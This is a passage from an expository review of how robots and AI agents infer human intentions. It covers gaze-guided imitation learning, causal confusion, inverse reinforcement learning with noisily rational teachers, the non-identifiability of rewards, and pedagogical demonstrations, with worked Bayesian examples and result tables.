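It is much less clear that the agents learned anything about the player. The researchers also tested maps of whatever had just moved on the screen in place of the gaze maps. With 15 minutes of play, cloning from observation improved by 134% with the motion maps and 161% with the gaze maps. Gaze had a larger advantage with 300 minutes. But motion maps contain no information about anyone's intentions, so at least with little data, much of the benefit seems to come from having any sensible hint about where to look.

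### Gaze as a hint for robots

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar loss to vision-language-action models (VLAs). Twenty people operated a robot remotely by watching its camera feed on a screen, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each person gave 15 demonstrations of each of 40 tasks, for a total of 12,000. Because the operators were watching the robot's own camera feed, each recorded gaze point was already a position in an image the robot could learn from.

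The robot has several cameras, but the operator sees only one view at a time. Software therefore estimates where the same spot appears in the other views, and falls back on the centre of the image when it can't find a reliable match. The VLA divides each image into patches and calculates how relevant each patch is to the instruction. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, S)$$

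where $G$ is the share of the operator's gaze that fell on each patch, $S$ is the share of the network's attention, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the hint. After training, the robot works without an eye tracker.

Pani and colleagues tested the method on 18 real tasks, with 100 trials per task for each version of the robot. Gaze raised the average success rate from 48.1% to 58.6%. Every task improved, by between 3 percentage points (hammering a nail) and 25 (putting a cup on a plate). When the researchers moved objects or added clutter, gaze raised the success rate from 40.3% to 50.3%. It also improved a second type of VLA.

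On six of the tasks, the researchers varied the strength of the hint and compared real gaze with substitutes.

| Attention target during training | Strength $\lambda$ | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.5 |
| Real gaze | 0.001 | 73.5 |
| Real gaze | 0.01 | 58.0 |
| Real gaze | 10 | 38.0 |
| Gaze predicted by a model | Not varied | 67.2 |
| Centre of the image | Not varied | 55.5 |
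| All patches equally | Not varied | 49.5 |

Real gaze data worked best, but only when training weakly encouraged the robot to attend to where people looked. When training encouraged this strongly, the robot did far worse than one with no gaze data. This may be because people notice objects at the edge of their vision or remember where objects are, and a robot that attends only to the gaze point would miss them.

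Predicted gaze still produced more than half of the improvement. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Pani and Yang (2026) had already used predicted gaze alone to raise average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, from 82.0% to 90.8%. A strong version of the same hint lowered success to 41.6%. The demonstrations came with no eye recordings, so the robot benefited from a general tendency in where people look, rather than from where its individual teachers looked.

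A substitute for human gaze may work better than gaze itself. In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to choose the objects a policy should attend to. The model takes frames from a demonstration, generates a description of the task, and then picks out the objects that matter for the expert's current action. For example, a carrot matters if the expert is picking it up, but not if the expert is dicing the tomato next to it. In simulated driving on familiar routes, the method scored 62.4, compared with 47.8 for plain behavioural cloning, and it beat the best of six methods that used human gaze by more than two points.

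This is consistent with the GazeAct result because the GazeAct substitute predicts where a person would look, whereas the vision-language model estimates which objects are important. Drivers also see a great deal without looking directly at it. The vision-language model comes closer than any of the gaze losses to inferring what the expert is doing, but it does this before the policy trains. The policy receives only a map of important places and need not represent the expert's goal.

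### Predicting the gaze point before moving

In the methods above, gaze adjusts what a network attends to. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *GazeVLA*, made it a separate step in the robot's decision. Their policy first predicts where a person would look, and then chooses a movement based partly on that prediction:

$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}, i_t \mid s_t, o_t, \ell) = \pi_\theta(i_t \mid o_t, \ell)\cdot \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid i_t, s_t, o_t, \ell)$$

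Here $o_t$ is the camera image, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $s_t$ is the position of the robot's arms and hands. The first factor on the right predicts $i_t$, a single point in the image, which Li and colleagues call the intention. The second factor produces the next stretch of movement, $a_{t:t+H}$. Given the instruction "put the cup on the shelf", the network might first predict a point on the cup and move the robot's hand toward it. Once the robot is holding the cup, the network might predict a point on the shelf.

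Li and colleagues first trained the network to predict people's gaze and hand movements, using 13 collections of first-person video with more than 150 million frames. They then trained it further on a small set of demonstrations for each task. For stacking blocks, they used 50 demonstrations on the robot and 100 by people. Only the human demonstrations included gaze data, so the robot had to learn about gaze from those. The researchers asked the people who gave them to move like a robot and focus on relevant objects, so their gaze wandered less than it would in an ordinary kitchen.

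The trained robots collected fruit, put a remote control in a drawer, stacked blocks, tightened a screw, moved a bottle and typed four letters. Their success rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than that of $\pi_{0.5}$, the strongest rival VLA. But the researchers fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ only on the robot demonstrations, whereas GazeVLA also learned from the human ones, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from gaze.

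Li and colleagues trained a version of GazeVLA on the same data but without the gaze step, and tested both versions on picking up and placing fruit. The full version succeeded in 19 of 20 familiar trials and in 20 of 30 with new positions, objects or backgrounds. Without gaze, the scores were 16 of 20 and 16 of 30, a modest difference in a small experiment. Leaving out the first-person videos lowered the scores much more, to 13 of 20 and 3 of 30.

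While the robot was collecting fruit, the researchers moved the predicted gaze point to a different fruit, and the robot picked up that one instead. This is better evidence that the robot uses the gaze point than a linear probe could give, because a probe can show only that a network contains some information.

The robot's success also depended on where the gaze points came from. It collected all the fruit in 65% of trials with its own predicted points, and did equally well with live gaze from a person. Points chosen by a vision-language model gave 50%, and random points gave 25%. Li and colleagues think human gaze works better than the vision-language model's points because it moves ahead to the next target. When they switched off the gaze step, success fell to 40%. This drop probably exaggerates the value of gaze, because the network had learned to rely on it.

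### Does GazeVLA learn why people act?

Li and colleagues say that their work goes "beyond learning what humans do to understanding why they do it". This claim is reasonable. A robot with a gripper cannot copy the movements of five fingers, but it can aim for the object that the person was looking at. Gaze also comes before the movement and depends on the task, so it is closer to the source of the action than the hand's path is. If someone looks at a lemon while reaching into a bowl of fruit, we would say that she intends to pick up the lemon.

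When the researchers keep an image the same but change the instruction, the predicted gaze point and hand movement change to suit the new instruction, so GazeVLA is not just picking out the most striking object in the picture. These examples are illustrations without a success rate, but they fit the rest of the evidence. The gaze point can also specify something the instruction leaves open, such as which fruit to take first in "Collect the fruit."

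The point marks the place where a person would be about to act. It can be quite precise, such as the hole that a thread has to pass through. The points can also follow the order of the steps in a task. When the robot puts away the remote control, for instance, they move between the drawer and the remote as each becomes relevant.

But an intention, as Bratman and Tomasello understand it, includes a goal and a plan for reaching it, and two image coordinates leave most of that out. A person may look at the same point on a cup whether she is going to lift it, wash it or push it aside. The point also doesn't show what she would do if her first attempt failed, or why she is acting. A teacher who puts a cup on a shelf to tidy up may look at the same spot as one who wants to keep it away from a toddler.

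The changed-instruction examples also show that the robot gets its purpose from the researchers' instruction. GazeVLA starts with a stated task and predicts where a person would look. To learn why someone was acting, it would have to do the reverse and infer an unstated goal from her gaze and movements. The robot also doesn't need a person in front of it when it performs the task. The "intention" it predicts is closer to an average of where people look in similar situations, and doesn't belong to any particular person.

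This becomes a problem when the instruction and the gaze disagree. Li and colleagues report that the robot's performance drops significantly when the instruction specifies the fruit on the left but the gaze point is on the fruit to the right. A human helper might suspect that the glance was a distraction, or ask which fruit the person meant. GazeVLA has no separate estimate of the person's goal to help it decide between them. The researchers can make it rely more or less on gaze by changing the training weights, but this sets a general preference and does not help it judge which source to follow in a particular case.

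GazeVLA would also learn to let go too early from the demonstration with the dropped cup, just as a policy trained by behavioural cloning would. Its data would show that the cup never reached the place the teacher was looking at, which is a good clue that something went wrong, but the training objective doesn't use this mismatch.

GazeVLA learns a little about why people move as they do. It can represent that a hand is moving left because its target is on the left. But it doesn't learn why the person chose that target, so calling the gaze point an intention overstates what it learns.

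Researchers could adapt the ladle task into a fairer test. They could let a robot watch a teacher put the ladle between the bowl and the plate, without telling the robot which instruction she had received. They would then move the bowl and the plate apart and see where the robot put the ladle. To succeed, the robot would have to work out from the teacher's gaze which object she cared about.

### Letting the user's eyes choose the target

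*Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that responds to a particular person's gaze while the robot is working. It is meant for choices that are awkward to put into words, such as picking one of several similar cups. The user wears camera glasses that track her eyes, looks at the cup she wants and says a keyword. Software finds the cup's outline in her view, searches the robot's view for the most similar object and draws a contour around it. The robot then follows a general instruction such as "pick up the outlined object".

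The part of the network that generates movements also receives a code for the object's position and appearance. If it matters which part of the object the robot touches, the software adds a heatmap around the spot where the user looked. This lets the user choose whether a humanoid robot grasps a hammer by its handle, head or neck.

Zuo and colleagues tested Gaze2Act on 15 tasks, with 50 trials of each. It succeeded 83.5% of the time, while the best competing system, which received the most specific verbal description available, succeeded 41.5% of the time. In tasks that required choosing a whole object, Gaze2Act chose correctly in 93% of trials, compared with 68% for the same competitor. Verbal descriptions sometimes worked just as well as gaze. With one group of similar cups, another language-based system chose correctly in 96% of trials and Gaze2Act in 92%.

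Changing the target halfway through a movement was much harder. Gaze2Act completed the new task in 14 of 30 trials, while the two competing methods completed it in 4 and 5.

Unlike GazeVLA, this robot acts on what a real person wants at that moment, but its policy never learned to interpret gaze. The training data contained no eye tracking, only demonstrations in which the targets were marked afterwards, and the policy learned to act on the marked object. If the user clicked on the cup with a mouse instead, the software could draw the same contour and the robot could behave in the same way.

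The system also relies heavily on the keyword, because people look at many things they don't want and the keyword marks which look counts. The user is therefore deliberately showing the robot her choice, which is more like pointing than like the teacher's unguarded glance at the shelf. The robot doesn't need to recognise that she is communicating or have joint attention with her.

Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes the user is looking at her intended target, although people sometimes look around or let their eyes drift. If a wasp landed on a neighboring cup just as she said the keyword, she might glance at it, and the robot would fetch the wrong cup.

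## Inferring the goal behind a demonstration

A gaze point shows roughly where a teacher is about to act, but not what she wants to achieve. A robot can infer her goal from the whole demonstration using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which searches for a reward function that would explain her actions. The robot can then use ordinary RL to maximise that reward. If it infers that the teacher wanted the cup on the shelf, it can plan a route around a chair that somebody later leaves in the way. A cloned policy is learned only from the teacher's movements, which include no example of avoiding a chair.

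A reward function is also usually much more compact than the policy that maximises it, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They add that learning the reward is better when a machine must outperform its teacher.

### How copying goes wrong

Behavioural cloning can fail even when it predicts the teacher's actions almost perfectly. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a person. Both receive a view of the road, but the first also receives a view of the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The first network therefore learns to brake when the light is on. This rule works well on the recordings, but on a real road the light comes on only after the network has braked, so nothing triggers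 the network to brake when a pedestrian steps out. The second network drives well despite having less information.

This is causal confusion, the problem that gaze data helped reduce in the Atari agents. De Haan and colleagues produced it deliberately in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. In Pong, they printed that action as a number in the corner of the screen. The network given the number predicted the expert's moves better than one without it, but scored lower when it played.

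The same pattern appeared in another group's experiment, which used the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that was given the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one that was not, but it had about twice as many collisions (6.49 compared with 3.38). An imitator that has misunderstood the driver can therefore look like the better one if the test measures only prediction.

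To correct the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could act with any selection of its inputs hidden. They tested different selections and used the resulting rewards to estimate which inputs mattered. In the two control tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of attempts. In Pong, it kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number. But even if the method identifies the pedestrian as what made the driver brake, it doesn't identify her goal, which was to avoid hitting him.

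*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls causal confusion a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. Its examples include vision-language-action models that largely ignore changes to the instruction because they rely mostly on the camera images. A robot running such a model might put a cup on the shelf when the teacher asked for it in the sink, because the kitchen looks like one where cups go on shelves. IRL does not remove the danger, since a program could infer that the driver wanted the brake light on.

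### The noisily rational teacher

To infer a goal from actions, a robot needs some idea of how people with different goals would act. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, which assumes that people tend to pick better actions but sometimes pick worse ones:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a')\big)}$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ to someone whose goal is $g$, and the sum covers every available action. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best action. If $\beta$ is zero, she acts at random, and if it is very large, she hardly ever makes a mistake. Much of the reward learning used to train today's language models applies a similar formula to people's choices between two answers.

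The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the goal:

$$P(g \mid s_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) \propto P(g) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

$P(g)$ is the prior, the probability the robot assigned to each goal before it observed any actions. For each goal, the robot multiplies the prior by the probability of each observed action under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

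Suppose the teacher is holding a cup and has one of two goals. Goal A is to put it on the shelf and goal B is to put it in the sink. The robot thinks they are equally likely and sets $\beta$ to 1. The teacher can step left, towards the shelf, or right, towards the sink. A step to the left has value 2 under goal A and value 1 under goal B, and a step to the right has the reverse. She steps left. The probability of that step is

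$$P(\text{left} \mid A) = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.73 \qquad P(\text{left} \mid B) = \frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^2} \approx 0.27$$

The priors are equal, so they cancel out, and the robot's belief in A rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If she takes a second step to the left with the same values, it rises to

$$P(A \mid \text{left, left}) = \frac{0.73^2}{0.73^2 + 0.27^2} \approx 0.88$$

The robot's belief depends heavily on how rational it assumes she is. If $\beta$ were 3, a single step would raise that belief to 0.95, but if $\beta$ were 0, no number of steps would change it.

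In theory, this method can handle the dropped cup. If the teacher had wanted the cup on the floor, she could have let go of it straight away, so each step towards the shelf is evidence that she did not want it there. The drop is evidence that she did, but a long enough walk outweighs it. The robot could then plan its own way to put the cup on the shelf. The model is still crude, because it treats the drop as a poor choice when the teacher did not choose to let go. It also assumes that she is only trying to complete the task, whereas a teacher who wants the robot to understand her may move differently.

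### How well the model matches people

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals in a similar way. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals. When the animation paused partway, they rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched complete journeys and predicted which route the dot would take from a new starting place.

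The researchers compared the answers with three versions of the Bayesian model, each with different assumptions about goals, and with a simple rule that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the method assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
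| The goal stays the same | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The dot may make a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule did almost as well as the best Bayesian model. The difference came mainly from mazes with a gap in the wall. In some of these, the dot went around the wall, and its latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well. The simple rule uses only the last step, so it rated the two goals about equal. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. Twelve-month-olds may reason in a similar way when they treat a toy dog's leap down the chimney as more significant if the door was open.

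The high correlations are good evidence that people weigh actions against the alternatives, but weaker evidence for any particular account of what people think a goal is, since no version of the model did best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues also gave the model the possible goals, the layout of the maze and the penalty for each movement. They assumed that the dot could see the whole maze, so the model cannot represent a mistaken belief. It would therefore infer the wrong goal for the teacher who reaches for the wrong cup because a box hides the right one.

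### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The same movements with a cup could come from a teacher who is tidying up or from one who is keeping it away from her toddler. A reward function that gives zero for everything also fits the movements, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell described this problem, which they called degeneracy, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives the robot a definite answer, but the answer may not match the teacher's goal.

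The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their method produces a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's reward function, even if it never recovers that function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) provides a way to work out whether the remaining ambiguity matters for a particular use. A robot can ignore the difference between tidiness and child safety if it will only ever shelve cups in this kitchen, but not if it will also put away knives.

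Observing the teacher in several environments can narrow down her possible goals. If the only free shelf is low enough for the toddler to reach, a teacher who cares about tidiness will use it and one who cares about safety won't. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that sufficiently different environments can make the reward identifiable for a class of agents that choose in the Boltzmann manner. Observing the same agent with two different discount rates also works, much like watching the teacher when she is patient and again when she is in a hurry.

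### Rational and anti-rational teachers

A deeper problem arises when the robot does not know how rational the teacher is, and more environments don't solve it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's habits, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

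For any planner $p$, we can define an opposite planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. If we give this planner the opposite reward, the two reversals cancel out:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A teacher who wants the cup on the shelf and acts sensibly therefore behaves exactly like one who wants to keep it off the shelf and always does the opposite of what would help. The robot cannot tell them apart by watching, however many kitchens it sees them in. In the two-goal calculation, if the robot sets $\beta$ to −1, meaning that it assumes the teacher prefers worse actions, her first step towards the shelf lowers its belief that the shelf is her goal from 0.5 to 0.27.

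The second teacher is a stranger explanation than the first, but we can't rule her out for being more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a program describing the first teacher needs only two extra minus signs to describe the second. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one, such as that the teacher has no preferences and just happens to behave this way. A realistic account takes more information because it has to say which of her actions were mistakes and how large her biases are. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove this last point, but their conjecture is plausible.

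They illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand and chooses to match Bob's bet. She may want his money and think that her cards will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has an even better hand. Her action fits both explanations, although an observer who could read the procedure in her head might tell which was true.

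Nobody would seriously suspect the teacher of trying to keep the cup off the shelf. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and argue that people must share assumptions they could not have learned from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. For example, people might assume that others usually do what helps them get what they want, or that someone who groans when a cup falls didn't want it to fall. A designer can build such assumptions into a robot, and the Boltzmann model with a positive $\beta$ already contains one.

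That assumption is often too simple. The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, but people make the same mistake again and again. Suppose the teacher has moved her cups to a new cupboard and keeps going to the old one out of habit. With the numbers from the earlier example, after two mistakes a robot would be 88% sure that she wanted something from the old cupboard, and after five it would be 99% sure.

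Researchers have therefore tried to model human error more closely. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work that infers a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as failing to plan far ahead. Another method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who errs systematically. Both methods are sensible, but they too need a starting assumption, such as that the person is nearly rational. Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the true relationship between people's preferences and behaviour is very complex, so any such model will be wrong to some extent.

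### Letting a language model suggest the goals

In the classic version of Bayesian goal inference, the designer lists the possible goals in advance, but a language model can write the list instead. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tests this with a character looking for lunch. The character starts near a Chinese restaurant, walks on until it can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then goes back and eats Chinese food. An observer would naturally conclude that it wanted Japanese food.

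The language model GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the character's tastes and estimated how likely each move would be under each of them. Bayes' rule then turned these estimates into a probability for each hypothesis. This method gave a 48.4% probability that the character liked Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. When asked directly for the probabilities, GPT-4o gave this hypothesis 1.2%, or 11.9% if it reasoned step by step. Two prompting methods that were more elaborate made it more confident that the character preferred Chinese food. It had mistaken the outcome for the goal, like a robot that puts the second cup on the floor. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these low scores may not apply to current models, but the test is a good one because the outcome and the goal differ.

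Two newer systems also use language models for part of the inference, though both start from a supplied list of possible goals. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model receives a sequence of block-stacking moves and scores each goal. When it has seen only one move and that move fits every goal, it sometimes correctly scores them equally. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot see the same construction from different sides. The language model predicts what the person would do under each possible target, and the robot compares these predictions with what the person did.

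Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, did without a fixed list. Their robot helps someone cook, and its language model adds and removes possible dishes as the person speaks and acts. If the person asks for a quick Italian dinner and boils some water, the robot might fetch pasta and then ask whether they want red or white sauce. It asks a question when

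$$-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g) > C_q(t)\,\log n$$

The left side is the entropy of the robot's beliefs, a measure of its uncertainty. On the right, $n$ is the number of plausible goals and $C_q(t)$ is the cost of interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls. If two dishes are equally likely, the entropy is $\log 2$, so the robot asks whenever the cost is below 1. Ghose and colleagues report significantly fewer mistakes than with methods that used only speech or only actions. Asking also lets the person correct a wrong guess before the robot acts on it.

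### Writing goals and habits as programs

Most IRL methods now store the inferred reward in a neural network, which is difficult to inspect. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), from Apple researchers, stores it as code. A language model compared states from expert demonstrations with states from random behaviour, then wrote Python functions that gave the expert's states higher scores. It repeatedly revised the best functions using the cases they had scored wrongly. An RL agent then trained on the best function, and its behaviour provided new cases for the next round.

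On a simulated four-legged robot, agents trained on GRACE's reward scored 6,085, close to the 6,239 of agents trained on the true reward. A standard imitation method with 200 demonstrations scored 5,521. On a simulated humanoid, the standard method scored higher than GRACE, 6,521 to 5,921. These scores show that the reward code was good enough to train on. They don't show whether it matched what the expert was trying to do, though a person can read the code to check. GRACE would have trouble with the dropped cup, because its basic method rewards whatever is typical of the demonstrations, and here that includes a cup on the floor.

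A program can also describe what someone does without specifying their goal. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that we often understand people this way. A driver who sees someone step onto a crossing doesn't need to know where they are going, only what people do at crossings. Their method, ROTE, uses a language model to write short programs that would produce the observed behaviour, such as picking up toys and placing them on chairs. It then applies Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they predict each action.

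ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than other methods, including behavioural cloning and one that inferred beliefs and goals. In a simple grid world, it predicted people's actions about as well as other people did. Accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence that a system represents goals. If there were no chairs, a script for putting toys on chairs would be little use unless it also recorded that the person wanted the toys off the floor.

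Stronger evidence comes from changing the inferred goal and seeing the prediction change to match. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network that makes this easy to test. It watches simulated pedestrians and estimates what kinds of place each one prefers and which of 24 places they believe are open. The part that predicts the destination receives only these estimates and the current path. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's preferences, the predicted destinations moved to suitable places. Marking a place as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs made it a less likely destination, although the effect was less straightforward. The network uses its estimates of beliefs and desires, but it learned to make them from a simulator that supplied the correct answers, which nobody could supply for real people.

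### Does choosing from a list count as understanding?

Doering and colleagues acknowledge that their network cannot learn goals or beliefs outside the sets they defined. Any program that only calculates probabilities over a designer's list has the same limit. Such a program still goes well beyond behavioural cloning, because it represents what the teacher wants separately from how she moved. A robot can use that representation to act in a new room or complete a job she failed to finish.

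The main weakness is that the probabilities have to add up to one, so the program divides all of the probability among the goals on its list even when none is right. Suppose the teacher is carrying the cup to a window just beyond the shelf. A robot whose list includes only the shelf and the sink will give the shelf a probability of 88% after two steps, with no sign that the true goal is missing.

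A designer could add a third option, "something else", under which the teacher is equally likely to step either way. If all three options start out equally likely and she steps towards the shelf, steps back towards the sink, and then repeats both steps, the probability of "something else" rises from 0.33 to 0.45. That gives the robot a reason to ask her what she is doing. The third option would help less if she were heading for the window, because two steps towards the window look the same as two steps towards the shelf, so the shelf would still be the most probable goal, at 0.62.

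People also have a limited stock of goals to choose from. A guest who has never heard of warming a teapot may be puzzled when the host fills it with hot water and empties it again, but can notice that none of the usual explanations fits, ask about it, and recognise the goal next time. The cooking robot can do some of this by revising its list and asking questions, but it relies on a language model to suggest the right dish.

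A program that picks the right goal from a list and acts on it understands the goal in a narrow sense. It can tell which of several things a person wants, but the designer decided what the person could want. It understands less about how the person plans to get what she wants. The version of Baker and colleagues' model that allows for a stop on the way comes closest to representing a plan. It can infer from several journeys that the dot's goal includes passing through a particular place, and predict that the dot will go there again from a new starting point.

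## Teachers who choose their actions to be understood

The goal-inference programs described so far assume that the teacher acts as she would if no one were watching. But a person who knows that a robot is watching may lift the cup higher than she needs to, pause in front of the right shelf, or take a longer route away from the sink to make her goal clearer. A program that assumes efficient movement could misclassify these movements as clumsy, although they may be the most helpful part of the lesson.

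### Showing and doing

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. A person who is allowed on the grass and is just going somewhere takes each route half the time. If she wants to show the robot that the grass is allowed, she should walk on it, because someone who wasn't allowed there would keep to the pavement.

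In *Showing versus Doing*, first published in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues express this reasoning as a formula. The teacher imagines an observer who assumes that she is only doing the task, and who uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function $R$ from her path $j$. She then favours paths that would lead this observer to the right answer:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

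The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly she favours them. Suppose the observer starts out undecided about whether the grass is allowed. If she walks on it, the observer becomes certain that it is allowed. If she takes the pavement, the observer's belief that the grass is allowed falls from one half to one third, because people who are allowed on the grass take the pavement only half as often as people who are not. With $\alpha = 1$, a teacher who wants to show that the grass is allowed walks on it with probability $1/(1 + 1/3)$, or 0.75. With $\alpha = 2$, the probability rises to 0.9.

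To find out whether people teach like this, Ho and colleagues ran two online experiments with 60 participants each. In the first, participants moved around a small grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the right one, while others earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their path. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people approached from the side that best ruled out the other goals. Participants with a partner did so 1.82 times out of three on average, compared with 1.05 for the rest, even though arriving at the goal would have revealed it anyway. They also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the formula did not predict.

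The other experiment used coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or took away two points, and the participants knew which. People who were showing walked over more of the safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. They returned to a square they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Walking this way makes it very clear which tiles are safe, though someone who only wanted to reach the other side would have no reason to do it. The two groups still earned similar numbers of points.

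Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard IRL program, which interprets every path as coming from someone who is only doing the task. The program learned the reward function better from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it, so a robot can benefit from good teaching without recognising that anyone is teaching it.

People do seem to recognise when someone has chosen an action to be understood, at least in simple cases. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026), Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues asked 60 people to place keys on trays so that a stranger could work out which door each key opened. The placements correlated closely (0.954) with the predictions of a model that weighed how informative each tray was against how convenient it was, but much less (0.316) with those of a model based only on convenience. Another 50 people then guessed which key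 opened which door. In one room, where a key lay halfway between two doors, people tended to choose door 2, apparently because a helpful person would have put a key for door 1 further to the left. But a model based only on distances predicted the guesses nearly as well overall (0.906, compared with 0.949), so this experiment is better evidence of how people teach than of how they learn.

### Artificial teachers and learners

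In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) used RL agents as both teachers and learners, so no person gave any of the demonstrations.

In the main experiment, simulated robot arms moved three coloured blocks. Each goal specified which blocks should be close together and which should be stacked on others, and 35 such arrangements were physically possible. The same movement could often serve several goals. Suppose the red and green blocks are side by side, the blue one is further away, and the teacher wants blue next to green. If the teacher pushes the blue block over to the other two, the learner can't tell whether blue was supposed to be near green or near red. If the teacher moves the green block to the blue one instead, the learner can tell that those two were meant to be together.

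The naive teacher practised until it could reach all the goals. The pedagogical teacher practised in the same way, but after each success it also tried to infer the goal from its own movements, using Bayesian inference with its own policy in place of the Boltzmann model. It received an extra reward if it inferred the goal correctly, so it gradually came to prefer movements that revealed its goal. In 500 situations set up so that two goals were easy to confuse, the naive teacher's demonstrations of the two goals had the same result 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher's.

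The literal learner watched a demonstration and used the same method, with its own policy, to infer the goal. The teacher then told it whether it was right. If it was, the learner kept the demonstration to learn from. In either case, it went on to practise the goal it had inferred. The pragmatic learner did the same, but also earned an extra reward whenever its own movements revealed the goal it was pursuing.

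The table gives the percentage of demonstrations whose goal the learner inferred correctly and the percentage of attempts in which it reached the goal it was given.

| Teacher and learner | Inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Reached, 100 per goal | Inferred, 1,000 per goal | Reached, 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 30.9 | 50.2 | 75.3 | 93.3 |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61.3 | 84.8 | 76.0 | 96.6 |
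| Pedagogical, literal | 49.6 | 62.7 | 80.0 | 94.5 |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69.2 | 89.4 | 84.7 | 97.1 |

Both changes helped, especially when demonstrations were scarce. With 100 demonstrations per goal, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues multiplied the two percentages to estimate how often a learner would both understand a demonstration and achieve the goal it showed. The result rose from 0.15 for the naive teacher and literal learner to 0.62 for the pedagogical teacher and pragmatic learner. The ranking was the same in a simpler game, where drawing an orange ball and then a pink one achieved two goals, while drawing the pink ball first achieved only one of them. The pedagogical teacher always drew the pink ball first to demonstrate only that goal.

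The "pragmatic" learner here becomes better at telling its own goals apart, then interprets the teacher as if the teacher were itself. The name is slightly misleading, because a pragmatic learner normally assumes that the teacher chose an action partly to reveal the goal, and this one makes no such assumption. The table supports this reading, since with 100 demonstrations per goal, the extra reward doubled the learner's accuracy with the naive teacher, which was not trying to reveal anything. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that neither agent has a model of the other, and suggest adding one. The method also suits agents with identical bodies and actions, because a robot with a gripper could not so easily use its own policy to interpret the movements of a human hand.

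### Assistance games

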